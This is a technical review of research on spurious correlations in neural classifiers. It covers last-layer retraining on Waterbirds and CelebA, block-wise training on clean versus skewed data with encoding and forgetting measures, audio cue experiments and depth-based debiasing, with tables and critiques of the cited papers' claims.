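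The test on grey backgrounds measures whether a network uses the bird to classify the image, because the whole network has to produce the answer. The networks trained on correlated data can do this when the background is plain grey. Measuring how well the type of bird can be decoded from a network's internal features when the background is visible requires a probe.

### Retraining the last layer

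Kirichenko and colleagues turned such a probe into a method for correcting networks, which they call deep feature reweighting. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on the correlated training set in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others. Run held-out images through the network and store the representation that would have reached the last layer. In ResNet-50, it consists of 2,048 numbers per image.
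3. Balance the held-out images by subsampling. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so this leaves 532.
4. Rescale each of the 2,048 numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then fit a new last layer by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the fit with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With labels y of +1 or −1 and a stored representation h, the regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

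average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + c · (sum of |w_j|)

The second term is a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because there are about four times as many weights as images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The researchers choose the penalty's strength, c, by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half.

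The table compares worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks. The last column gives average accuracy before and after retraining the last layer, with groups weighted as in training.

| Dataset | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
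| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels for every training image. On Waterbirds, retraining one layer also did about as well as training on balanced backgrounds from the start, which gave 91.9%.

The starting network's accuracy had little effect on its accuracy after retraining. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after. A network can therefore score much lower than another on the minority groups while representing the birds nearly as well.

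The choice of images for retraining matters more. When the researchers took the balanced subset from the training set instead of from held-out images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached only 80.7%. They then kept the blond men, the minority group in this experiment, out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, even though this network scored just 21.7% before retraining. This is probably because a network memorises minority images during training, so they no longer show how it represents new ones.

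Retraining more layers on the same few hundred balanced images did not help. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and retraining every layer from random weights gave 35.6% and 77.8%. The network can learn to reweight its existing features from that many images, but it needs far more to learn new ones.

### Where the features come from

These networks were all pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may not have come from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by leaving out one stage of training at a time.

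| Training before the last layer is retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the features the last layer needed came from ImageNet pretraining. The benchmark's 4,795 correlated images were too few for a network to learn good bird features from scratch. The experiment with three strengths of correlation is therefore weak evidence that networks learn core features from correlated data, because the networks may have kept features they already had. CelebA, whose training set is more than 30 times as large, provides better evidence because a network trained on it from random weights did nearly as well as a pretrained one.

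The researchers also trained networks from random weights on stacked images like those Murali and colleagues used later. The cue was a 0 or a 1 in the upper half. The core feature in the lower half was a digit (7 or 9), a garment (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). When the cue matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three combinations.

Blacking out the upper half, as Murali and colleagues did, is not a fair test of what the network has learned, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and a network that relies on the upper half may classify a blank one as a 1. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also fitted a linear probe to the final convolutional layer, using balanced images with both halves visible. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the probe classified the lower half almost as well as a network trained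 on the lower half alone. With a perfect correlation, the probe still did well on digits and garments but failed on vehicles.

Some of that success has little to do with learning the core feature. As a control, the researchers trained a network only on the 0s and 1s, then fitted a probe for the lower half. Nothing in this network's training rewarded learning about the lower half, yet the probe scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on vehicles. Features that detect pen strokes apparently also help to tell a coat from a dress. Among the networks trained with a perfect correlation, only the one for digits clearly beat its control, with about 99%. The networks for garments and vehicles did about as well as their controls, so there is no good evidence that they learned the core feature.

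A more gradual test used coloured digits in five classes, with each class tied to a colour. The networks were small and started from random weights.

| Share of training images with the class's usual colour | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
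| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to a correlation of 95%, the digits remain almost as readable from the network's features as in the network trained without a correlation, while accuracy falls by more than half. At higher correlations, the digits also become less readable. Retraining the last layer recovers nearly all the lost accuracy here when the cue is as strong as the background in Waterbirds, but for a nearly perfect cue, a balanced training set would also have to improve the features.

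### Retraining the last layer of balanced networks

If balancing mainly changes how a network weights its features, networks trained on balanced and on correlated data should perform equally well once their last layers are retrained. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained some networks in the standard way, some with group reweighting and some with group DRO, then retrained every network's last layer on the same balanced held-out images. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

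| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69% → 91% | 44% → 89% |
| Group reweighting | 68% → 91% | 49% → 85% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91% → 90% | 91% → 91% |

Group DRO's large advantage nearly disappears after retraining. Izmailov and colleagues report that no method then beat standard training by more than 1 to 2 points on any of their datasets, which also included satellite images and chest X-rays. They conclude that such methods mostly improve how the features are weighted.

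The result for group reweighting is less informative because the network trained for so long that reweighting had little effect on its accuracy. Pretraining also limits the conclusions we can draw, since all the networks started with the same good features. Both methods reuse the existing minority images, whereas a balanced collection of new photographs might improve the features more.

### Why retraining the last layer works

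Earlier work reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean that balance is not the whole explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason and rejected their first hypothesis.

That hypothesis started from neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority images dominate the average, so the last layer would learn a boundary that suits them. The representations of held-out images would not have collapsed, and retraining on them might find the maximum-margin boundary, which can be better for minority groups.

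The researchers measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes, Σ_A, with the spread between class averages, Σ_R:

NC1 = trace(Σ_A Σ_R⁺) / number of classes

Here Σ_R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_R (a substitute for the inverse, which Σ_R lacks). The measure is zero when collapse is complete. On all four benchmarks, it stayed well above zero, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values for training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other.

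The second half of the hypothesis also failed. The new last layer had not converged to the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps. The distance of a group's held-out examples from the boundary also predicted the group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of at most 0.53. Chaudhuri and colleagues' argument about the tails of a distribution concerns the maximum-margin boundary, so it probably does not explain last-layer retraining in practice either.

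The remaining explanation is that the held-out images are better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the amount of data constant and compared the results with standard training on all of it. Retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy was also very close to that of a network trained in one stage at the held-out set's ratio. This is what one would expect if the network had already learned the features and balance mattered mainly to the last layer.

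The pattern was clearest on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. To explain this, the researchers cite a finding that the best mixture for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

Differences in balance also explain much of the earlier success. On Waterbirds, the earlier study used part of the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. A related method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct class and γ is a setting. Minority images tend to have a low p, so they get more weight.

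Hill and colleagues leave open why standard training learns the core feature as well as the cue, and exactly how retraining shifts the weight from the cue to the core feature.

### Does the cue remain readable?

Qiu et al. partly answer the second question using small networks where one can see what each unit responds to. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten entries and the cue is the product of four others. The two agree in a fraction q of the examples.

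One group of units learned the cue early and kept responding to it, while the other gradually learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer on balanced data greatly reduced the weights on the cue units relative to those on the core units. Image networks showed signs of a similar division. When the researchers fitted one last layer to predict the cue and another to predict the core feature, very few units had large weights in both.

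When the correlation q was strong, the cue stayed readable in the network even after much longer training and with regularisation, but when q was around 0.6, the cue became less readable as the network learned the core feature.

A simplified model helps explain why the network also keeps using a strong cue. Suppose the core feature contributes C to the score for the correct label, and the cue contributes S when it agrees with the label and −S when it does not. With φ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the average loss is

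−q log φ(C + S) − (1 − q) log φ(C − S)

For any given C, the loss is lowest when

q / (1 + exp(C + S)) = (1 − q) / (1 + exp(C − S))

With q = 0.95 and no core feature (C = 0), the best S is log 19, or about 2.94. As C grows, the best S falls towards half that value, 1.47. Qiu et al. write that it falls to zero, but by the condition above, it is zero only when q = 0.5, and then it is zero for every C. The network classifies minority examples correctly once C exceeds S, so the cue can keep affecting its scores without causing mistakes.

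Balancing also affects how fast the network learns the core feature. Qiu et al. show that once a network relies fully on the cue, the gradient for learning the core feature is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without a correlation. With q = 0.95, this factor is 0.19, so the gradient would be about five times as large in a balanced network. Balancing could therefore produce better core features when training is short or data is limited.

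For photographs, there is good evidence that the cue remains readable after training on correlated data. Izmailov and colleagues also fitted probes for the cue, and on Waterbirds these identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. Retraining the last layer doesn't change the representation, so probes can still read the background just as well, even if the new last layer ignores it.

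Much less is known about networks trained on balanced photographs from the start. The closest evidence is the run with q around 0.6 and a calculation by Qiu et al. for networks with random starting weights. In that calculation, the initial push towards learning the cue is proportional to q − 0.5, so it disappears when the data is balanced. Such a network should learn the cue only if it helps with something else. A pretrained network, however, probably represents backgrounds already. Balanced training does not reward using those features, but it puts little pressure on the network to erase them, so the background may well stay readable. This prediction still needs a direct test, with probes for the background in networks trained on the 50% and 95% versions of Waterbirds.

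### Features that the last layer lacks

Retraining the last layer can only use features that reach that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, suspected that networks discard some useful features before they reach the last layer. They collected the features from every layer of a ResNet-50 and fitted a linear classifier with a penalty that favours using few of them. They then kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a new classifier to those, using balanced data both times.

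| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

The gain on skin lesions is small compared with the spread over five runs. The gain on CelebA is larger than chance would explain, but Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 88.3% there using only the last layer. Hameed and colleagues found that most of the selected features came from late layers. Networks may lose some useful information before the last layer, but the loss appears modest on these datasets.

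Texture gives a stronger counterexample. When an object's shape and texture point to different categories, a standard ImageNet network tends to go by texture, choosing the shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset whose images no longer carry the original textures, and this raised the figure to 34.0%. A network trained on the stylised images from the start chose the shape 81.4% of the time, so retraining the last layer could not produce most of the change. Both networks were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet than the standard network, which scored 76.0%. The one with the retrained last layer scored 65.1%, and the one trained on stylised images from the start scored 60.3%.

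In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared frozen networks with networks trained from the start on the same kind of cue. They overlaid each CIFAR10 photograph with one of ten textures and varied how often the texture matched the object. With ten classes, a match rate of 10% is balanced. The table gives accuracy on test images whose texture belonged to the wrong class.

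| Match rate in training | Frozen networks with a new classifier | Whole network trained | Whole network, after one more pass with a highly predictive texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The frozen networks have the same features in every row, but accuracy still falls from 56.9% to 11.4%, only because the classifier was trained on different images. How a classifier uses features can therefore change a lot while the features stay fixed. Similarly, a probe fitted to correlated images may miss an object feature that a probe fitted to balanced images can detect.

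When the whole network trains on the overlaid images, accuracy starts to fall at a lower match rate than when only the last layer trains. As the match rate rises from 10% to 75%, the frozen networks lose about a fifth of their accuracy, while the fully trained ones lose more than two thirds. The features themselves may have become worse, because the earlier layers can now adapt to the cue too. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two columns average over different architectures and the frozen networks included large pretrained ones.

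The last column shows whether early balanced training protects a network later. Park and colleagues found that one pass through data with a highly predictive texture removed most of the benefit, and after 48 passes every network classified entirely by texture. In a similar experiment with textured digits, more of the benefit survived the first pass. A small attention-based network scored 95.4% on conflicting images if the early match rate had been 25%, and 48.0% if it had been 100%. These scores measure which features a network uses, so they don't show whether the later training erased the object features or only gave the texture more weight. Retraining the last layer on balanced images after the 48 passes would help distinguish the two.

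## Block by block: training part of a network on clean data and part on skewed data

Retraining the last layer divides a network into its features and the layer that uses them. Tsoy and Nikola Konstantinov extended this idea by splitting each network into six blocks of layers, training some blocks on correlated images and the others on balanced images, and measuring how the choice affected accuracy. They found that the damage occurs in more than one part of the network. The early and middle blocks mostly make the cue easier to use, while the last layers mostly stop using the core feature.

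### The same images with and without a correlation

Tsoy and Konstantinov call their balanced training sets clean and their correlated ones skewed. A clean image still contains the cue.

The researchers used three datasets. In CIFAR10, the cue is a small handwritten digit blended into the upper left corner of each photograph, either faintly or strongly. Waterbirds and CelebA keep their usual cues, which are background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA. In the clean sets, each CIFAR10 photograph has a random digit and each Waterbirds bird has a random background. For CelebA, the researchers removed photographs until the groups were balanced.

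They made the skewed sets by starting with a clean set and replacing most of its images with versions in which the cue matches the label. They replaced 127 of every 128 images in what they call the common skew, and 15 of every 16 in the rare skew. The cue also matches the label by chance in some of the remaining images. If half the random backgrounds show water, the background agrees with the bird in 99.6% of the images under the common skew and in 96.9% under the rare one. Even the rare skew is slightly stronger than the 95% correlation in the usual version of Waterbirds.

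The clean and skewed sets are the same size, which removes one of the main doubts about the cow and bird experiment. In CIFAR10 and Waterbirds, the two sets also contain the same objects and birds, so the correlation is the only systematic difference. The CelebA comparison is less exact because replacing a blond man with a blond woman means using a different photograph.

### Training two networks in parallel

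For example, to have a network's early blocks learn from clean images and its late blocks from skewed ones, the experimenters train it alongside an ordinary network trained only on clean images.

1. Give both networks the same starting weights.
2. Draw a small batch of clean images and make a skewed version of the same batch.
3. Update the ordinary network on the clean batch and the mixed network on the skewed batch.
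4. Copy the early blocks of the ordinary network into the mixed network, overwriting what its own early blocks have just learned.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

The early blocks of the mixed network have then learned only from clean images, and its late blocks only from skewed ones. The experimenters swap the two kinds of data to get the opposite mixture.

In ordinary training, blocks adapt to each other as they develop. Training the early blocks first, freezing them and adding the rest afterwards would be simpler, but a block trained on finished features may learn something different. Training the blocks in parallel preserves their adaptation to each other, as well as the amount of data and the optimiser settings. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a new last layer to a finished network with a few hundred images.

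### Encoding and forgetting

Let E(a, b) be the error rate on clean test images of a network whose early blocks learned from data of type a and whose late blocks learned from data of type b, where C stands for clean and S for skewed. The damage to be explained is E(S, S) − E(C, C). Tsoy and Konstantinov define two measures for the early blocks:

encoding = E(S, S) − E(C, S)

forgetting = E(S, C) − E(C, C)

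Spurious feature encoding compares two networks whose late blocks both learned from skewed data, and measures how much error the skewed early blocks add by leading the late blocks to rely on the cue. Core feature forgetting compares two networks whose late blocks both learned from clean data, and measures how much accuracy those late blocks cannot recover because they receive worse features.

Each measure leaves a remainder that belongs to the late blocks:

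E(S, S) − E(C, C) = encoding + [E(C, S) − E(C, C)]

E(S, S) − E(C, C) = forgetting + [E(S, S) − E(S, C)]

A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds misclassifies 2.1% of the clean test images after clean training and 18.2% after training with the common skew, so the damage is 16.1 percentage points. Block 1 is the first convolution, and block 6 is the final linear layer. The researchers publish each block's share of the damage, which lets us calculate the approximate error rates of the mixed networks.

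| Number of early blocks | Early blocks clean, the rest skewed | Early blocks skewed, the rest clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 17.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 18.2% |

With four early blocks, encoding is 18.2 − 7.8 = 10.4 points, or about 65% of the damage, while forgetting is only 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8 points, or about 5%. The first four blocks of the skewed network are nearly as good a basis for recognising birds as those of the clean network if the last two blocks learn from clean data, but the choice of early blocks matters a great deal if the last two learn from skewed data.

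The row with five early blocks shows the effect of the last layer alone. Putting a clean last layer on skewed features lowers the error from 18.2% to 7.5%, which removes two thirds of the error added by skewed training. The remaining 5.4 points of added error come from the features, which are worse than the clean network's. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for the last layer's part, because the layer receives usable information about the bird but gives it too little weight.

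The opposite mixture in that row is more surprising, because a last layer trained on data with a 99.6% correlation does no measurable harm when it sits on clean features. Park and colleagues found that classifiers fitted to textured images became much less accurate as the texture became more predictive, even though the features were frozen. But those features came from general pretraining, while the clean features here come from training in which the cue was useless.

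A further test suggests that clean training makes the cue hard for a last layer to use. The researchers tested networks on CIFAR10 images in which the cue, a strong digit watermark, always matched the class. A VGG-11 trained entirely on skewed data misclassified 0.3% of them. With clean features and a skewed last layer, it misclassified 7.2%, the same as the fully clean network. The last layer would have avoided nearly all those errors if it had learned to use the digit. The clean features may no longer have contained a readable trace of the digit, or the trace may have been too faint for the last layer to pick up during training. A probe for the digit would distinguish these explanations.

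When the last two blocks both learned from skewed data, the error on the same images fell to 2.4%, so the first four blocks, trained on clean data, had not removed the information about the digit. The block-by-block results are some of the best evidence that balanced training changes a network's features as well as the weights the last layer gives them, but they do not show that the cue has disappeared.

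### No single block is responsible

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested four architectures: VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T (a more modern convolutional network) and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other). They used two optimisers, the procedures that use the loss to update the weights, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives fine-tuned networks' error rates on clean test images after training on clean data and on data with the common skew.

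| Network | CIFAR10, strong watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

These are average errors over a balanced test set, where a network that used only the background would misclassify half the birds.

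To test whether a single block causes the damage, the researchers changed one block at a time. A single skewed block in an otherwise clean network did very little damage. For ResNet-18 with the strong watermark, the six forgetting shares range from 0.2% to 5.1% and add up to less than 11% of the damage. Making one block clean in an otherwise skewed network often helped a lot. A clean block 4 removed 46% of the damage and a clean block 5 removed 66%, so the encoding shares add up to well over 100%.

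A chain would behave in much the same way. The cue has to pass through every block to influence the answer, so any block that passes it on poorly can obstruct it, and the same improvement can be credited to more than one block. Conversely, five clean blocks can compensate for a single skewed one.

Adding a clean block sometimes increased the error rate. When the researchers put a clean fifth block into a skewed VGG-11 on CelebA, the error rose from 21.3% to 32.5%. They suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying information about gender, so the surrounding blocks corrupted the core feature by mixing it with the cue. The network could still use the cue, misclassifying only about 0.5% of the test images when gender always matched hair colour. The researchers also excluded seven of the 3,840 fine-tuned networks because training had gone wrong, with high error on both clean and skewed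 data.

### Where the cue builds up

Because single blocks give such inconsistent sums, the researchers rely mainly on the approach in the Waterbirds example, which extends the early part of the network one block at a time. A block's share is the increase when it is added. The table gives the shares of encoding for two of the fine-tuned networks under the common skew.

| Cue | Network | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
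|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong watermark | DeiT-Ti | 1% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Strong watermark | ResNet-18 | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Background | DeiT-Ti | 1% | 19% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Background | ResNet-18 | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Gender | DeiT-Ti | 2% | 5% | 9% | 19% | 59% | 7% |
| Gender | ResNet-18 | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |

The watermark builds up earliest and gender latest, with the background in between. This fits the idea that simple cues need fewer layers. But even for the watermark, a digit in a fixed corner, block 4 contributes the largest share in all three convolutional networks. The first block contributes little in any fine-tuned network.

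Forgetting is far more concentrated, with the last layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it in all 12 combinations of network and dataset under the common skew. The block before it accounts for most of the rest. This helps explain why last-layer retraining works so well, since the last layer's share is the forgetting that training the last layer on clean data avoids.

The last layer's share of the forgetting depends on the strength of the correlation. For DeiT-Ti with the strong watermark, going from the rare to the common skew raised that share from 64% to 81%. The damage to the last layer's use of the features grew from about 3.3 to 11.4 points, while the damage to the features themselves grew from about 1.9 to 2.8 points.

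Pretraining also matters. A ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds from random weights had an error rate of 7.1% after clean training and 36.7% after skewed training. The last layer still accounted for 66% of the forgetting, but the remaining third was about 10 points. A clean last layer would therefore leave the error at about 17%, compared with 7.5% for the pretrained network. Without pretraining, balancing the data for the whole network can reduce error much more than balancing it for the last layer alone.

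The researchers also calculated how much of the difference in location each part of the design explains. For encoding, the choice of dataset explains 45.7% of the variance and the architecture 26.3%. For forgetting, the optimiser explains 33.5% and the strength of the skew 21.0%. The paper gives two sets of figures for the factors combined. In the introduction, dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% for encoding, and skew and optimiser together explain 62.3% for forgetting. In the results section, these figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. The individual figures add up to 72.0% and 54.5%, but factors that interact can jointly explain more than their sum, so it is unclear from the published table which set is right. The ranking of the factors is the same in both.

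The ranking of factors for forgetting does not hold for networks trained from random weights. In those networks, the optimiser explains only 2.1% of the variance, and dataset and architecture are the main factors.

### Fixes aimed at particular layers

If a cue did most of its harm in a known part of the network, one could correct only that part. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) takes this approach, identifying and suppressing features that the lower layers can compute easily so that the higher layers have to use richer information. The method needs no labels for the cue. Tiwari and Shenoy report relative gains of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and 3.2% on BAR, a set of human actions that usually occur in particular places.

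In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead retrained one block of a trained network on a small set of new data and froze the others. The best block to retrain depended on how the new data differed from the original training data. The first block was best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images, a middle block for new kinds of object within a familiar category, and the last layer for Waterbirds and CelebA. In each case, retraining the best block gave higher accuracy than retraining the whole network.

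In Lee and colleagues' explanation, corruption alters the pixels but not the relation between high-level features and labels, so the network needs new early layers. Balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds changes only which features predict the label, so a new last layer is enough. Forgetting was concentrated in the last layer, which supports this account, although the features below it were also somewhat worse. Lee and colleagues also note that freezing layers helps because the new data is scarce, and that tuning more of the network works better when data is plentiful.

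Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether encoding and forgetting predict which fixes work when no balanced data is available. They retrained three architectures on skewed data and, in one block or two neighbouring blocks, raised or lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) by a factor of 3 or the weight decay by a factor of 10. In another experiment, they froze every block except one. They then fitted a regression to predict how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered.

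| Change | Variance explained | Do encoding and forgetting help to predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 36% | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 54% | Yes |
| Higher weight decay | 7% | No |
| Lower weight decay | 5% | No |
| All blocks frozen except one | 32% | Yes |

Lowering the learning rate tended to help more in blocks with high encoding, which makes sense if a lower rate slows the blocks that would otherwise pick up the cue. But the percentages overstate the value of the two measures, because the regression also includes terms for whether the block was the first or the last. The researchers fitted the regression to the same three datasets they used to calculate encoding and forgetting, so how well it would predict results on a new dataset is unknown.

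Measuring encoding and forgetting also requires clean data, and anyone who has enough for that could train on it directly. The measures are therefore more useful as evidence that no single method suits every case. A method that suppresses the cue in the lower layers has a reasonable chance of working against a watermark in a vision transformer, but it would probably act too early in the network for gender in CelebA, where most of the encoding happens just before the last layer. The researchers conclude that such fixes should be specific to the dataset and architecture.

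### A gap from the first stage in audio

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) looked for cues at different stages of networks that classify sounds. They mixed a foreground sound, such as a cough, with an unrelated background 8 decibels quieter, such as a vacuum cleaner. In each task, the network gets one or five labelled clips of each sound and must classify new ones. In matched tasks, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the labelled clips of their class, and in mismatched tasks they don't. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much the classification depends on the background.

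The researchers took features from several stages of a small convolutional network (Conv64F) and a 12-layer residual network (ResNet12), then applied four classification rules to each. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points with five labelled clips per class.

| Stage | Distance to class average | Linear classifier | Cosine classifier | Matching of local features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
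| Conv64F, first | 6.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Conv64F, third | 5.5 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| ResNet12, first | 6.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| ResNet12, third | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

The gap is present from the first stage. In ResNet12, it grows in deeper layers with the linear classifier and local matching, but shrinks slightly between the first and third stages with the other two rules. Abu Ayoub and colleagues' statement that the gap grows in deeper layers of ResNet12 is therefore true for only two of the four rules. In the main experiments, which used the final features, the average gap over the four rules was larger, at 9.3 points for the convolutional network and 9.6 for ResNet12, though local matching on ResNet12 had a gap of only 5.7 points.

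This is compatible with the results for images, even though the first block there contributes almost nothing to encoding, because the two experiments measure different things. The background is part of the recording, so the first stage of almost any network will pass some of it on, and it will affect a classifier that compares early features. Encoding measures only the difference between skewed and clean training. If the first block passes on the background equally well after either kind of training, its encoding is zero even though its output contains the cue.

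The audio experiment compared matched and mismatched test clips, not networks trained on correlated and balanced data, and the stage-by-stage analysis had no untrained network as a control. The results show that the cue is available from the start, but not that training put it there.

### Do deeper networks prefer the cue?

*DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) argues that deep networks are more likely than shallow ones to learn a cue, which seems to contradict the idea that easy cues need few layers.

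Their argument concerns the rank of a feature, roughly the number of independent dimensions needed to represent it. They treat colour as having a lower rank than the identity of a digit. Deeper layers tend to have fewer effective dimensions available, so a feature that takes up many of them is less likely to survive. According to their theorem, the probability that a feature of rank r survives to depth d is bounded by a quantity proportional to

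ρ(d) · r^(−d)

where ρ(d) is the effective rank of the representation at that depth. The second factor shrinks faster with depth when r is large.

The theorem assumes that all the features predict the label equally well, but in a correlated training set with minority groups, the core feature predicts it better. The proof also has a gap where it replaces (1 + k/r)^d with k^d · r^(−d) (k is the difference in rank between two features). As r grows, the first expression approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so this step does not establish the stated rate.

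The experiments, which used coloured digits and fully connected networks with three, four or five layers, are stronger evidence. In untrained networks, both colour and digit became harder to read from the second-to-last layer as depth increased, but the digit became harder to read faster than colour did. Early in training, colour quickly became readable in both the three-layer and five-layer networks, while the digit remained more readable in the three-layer one.

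They turned this into a method for correcting networks. A deep and a shallow branch process the same image, and a shared classifier f receives the sum of their features:

prediction = softmax(f(deep features + shallow features))

Since only the sum has to predict the label, the branches can learn different features. On coloured digits with 1% minority images, a five-layer branch learned the colour and a three-layer branch learned the digit. Tested alone on images whose colour conflicted with the digit, the five-layer branch was right 1.9% of the time and the three-layer branch 83.2%. When both branches had five layers, their accuracies were 44.9% and 17.3%, with standard deviations of 22 and 8 points, because the branch that learned the colour varied from run to run.

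In a second stage, a new network of any depth learns to imitate the shallow branch and complement the deep one. On a balanced test set of coloured digits, this network scored 85.2%, compared with 50.3% for standard training. The training set doesn't need labels for the cue, but the researchers tuned the method on a small balanced validation set that had them.

Hermann et al. also found that depth increased the bias towards an easily available feature in controlled experiments. Across real architectures, however, depth does not reliably predict this bias. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the object in corrupted CIFAR10 photographs after 200 training steps. Accuracy was 18.7% for an 8-layer residual network, 24.3% for a 32-layer one and 12.9% for a 50-layer one. In the experiments on blocks, the watermark harmed VGG-11 more than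 the deeper ResNet-18, with or without pretraining, although these networks differ in more than depth.

This is compatible with the view that networks recognise easy cues in early layers. Prediction depth compares layers within one network, while *DeNetDM* compares whole networks of different depths. A deep network could recognise the colour in its first layer and then lose much of the digit in later layers, while a shallow network would recognise the colour just as early but have fewer layers in which to lose the digit. The colour would then be both the easiest feature to compute and the one most likely to survive. The results do conflict with the simpler inference that a core feature which takes more layers to recognise must be safer in a deeper network.

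### What a later decision could mean

The block results also affect how to interpret the claim that balancing moves a network's decision to a later layer. Murali and colleagues found that prediction depths for cows and birds peaked at layer 1 of a ResNet-18 after correlated training. In the Waterbirds experiments, which used the same architecture and a similar cue, the first block accounted for 7% of encoding in the pretrained network and 17% in the one trained from random weights. It accounted for 3% or less of forgetting. A peak at layer 1 is therefore poor evidence that the damage from correlated training occurs in the first layer.

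Changing only the last layer can also raise prediction depth. For example, a network might classify a cow on water as a bird, with the nearest neighbours voting "bird" from layer 1 onwards, which gives a depth of 1. Suppose a last layer trained on balanced data then replaces the original and changes the network's prediction to "cow". The representations in the earlier layers have not changed, so their neighbours still vote "bird", and the depth jumps to the last layer. For a cow on grass, the prediction and the depth stay the same, so the mean depth rises.

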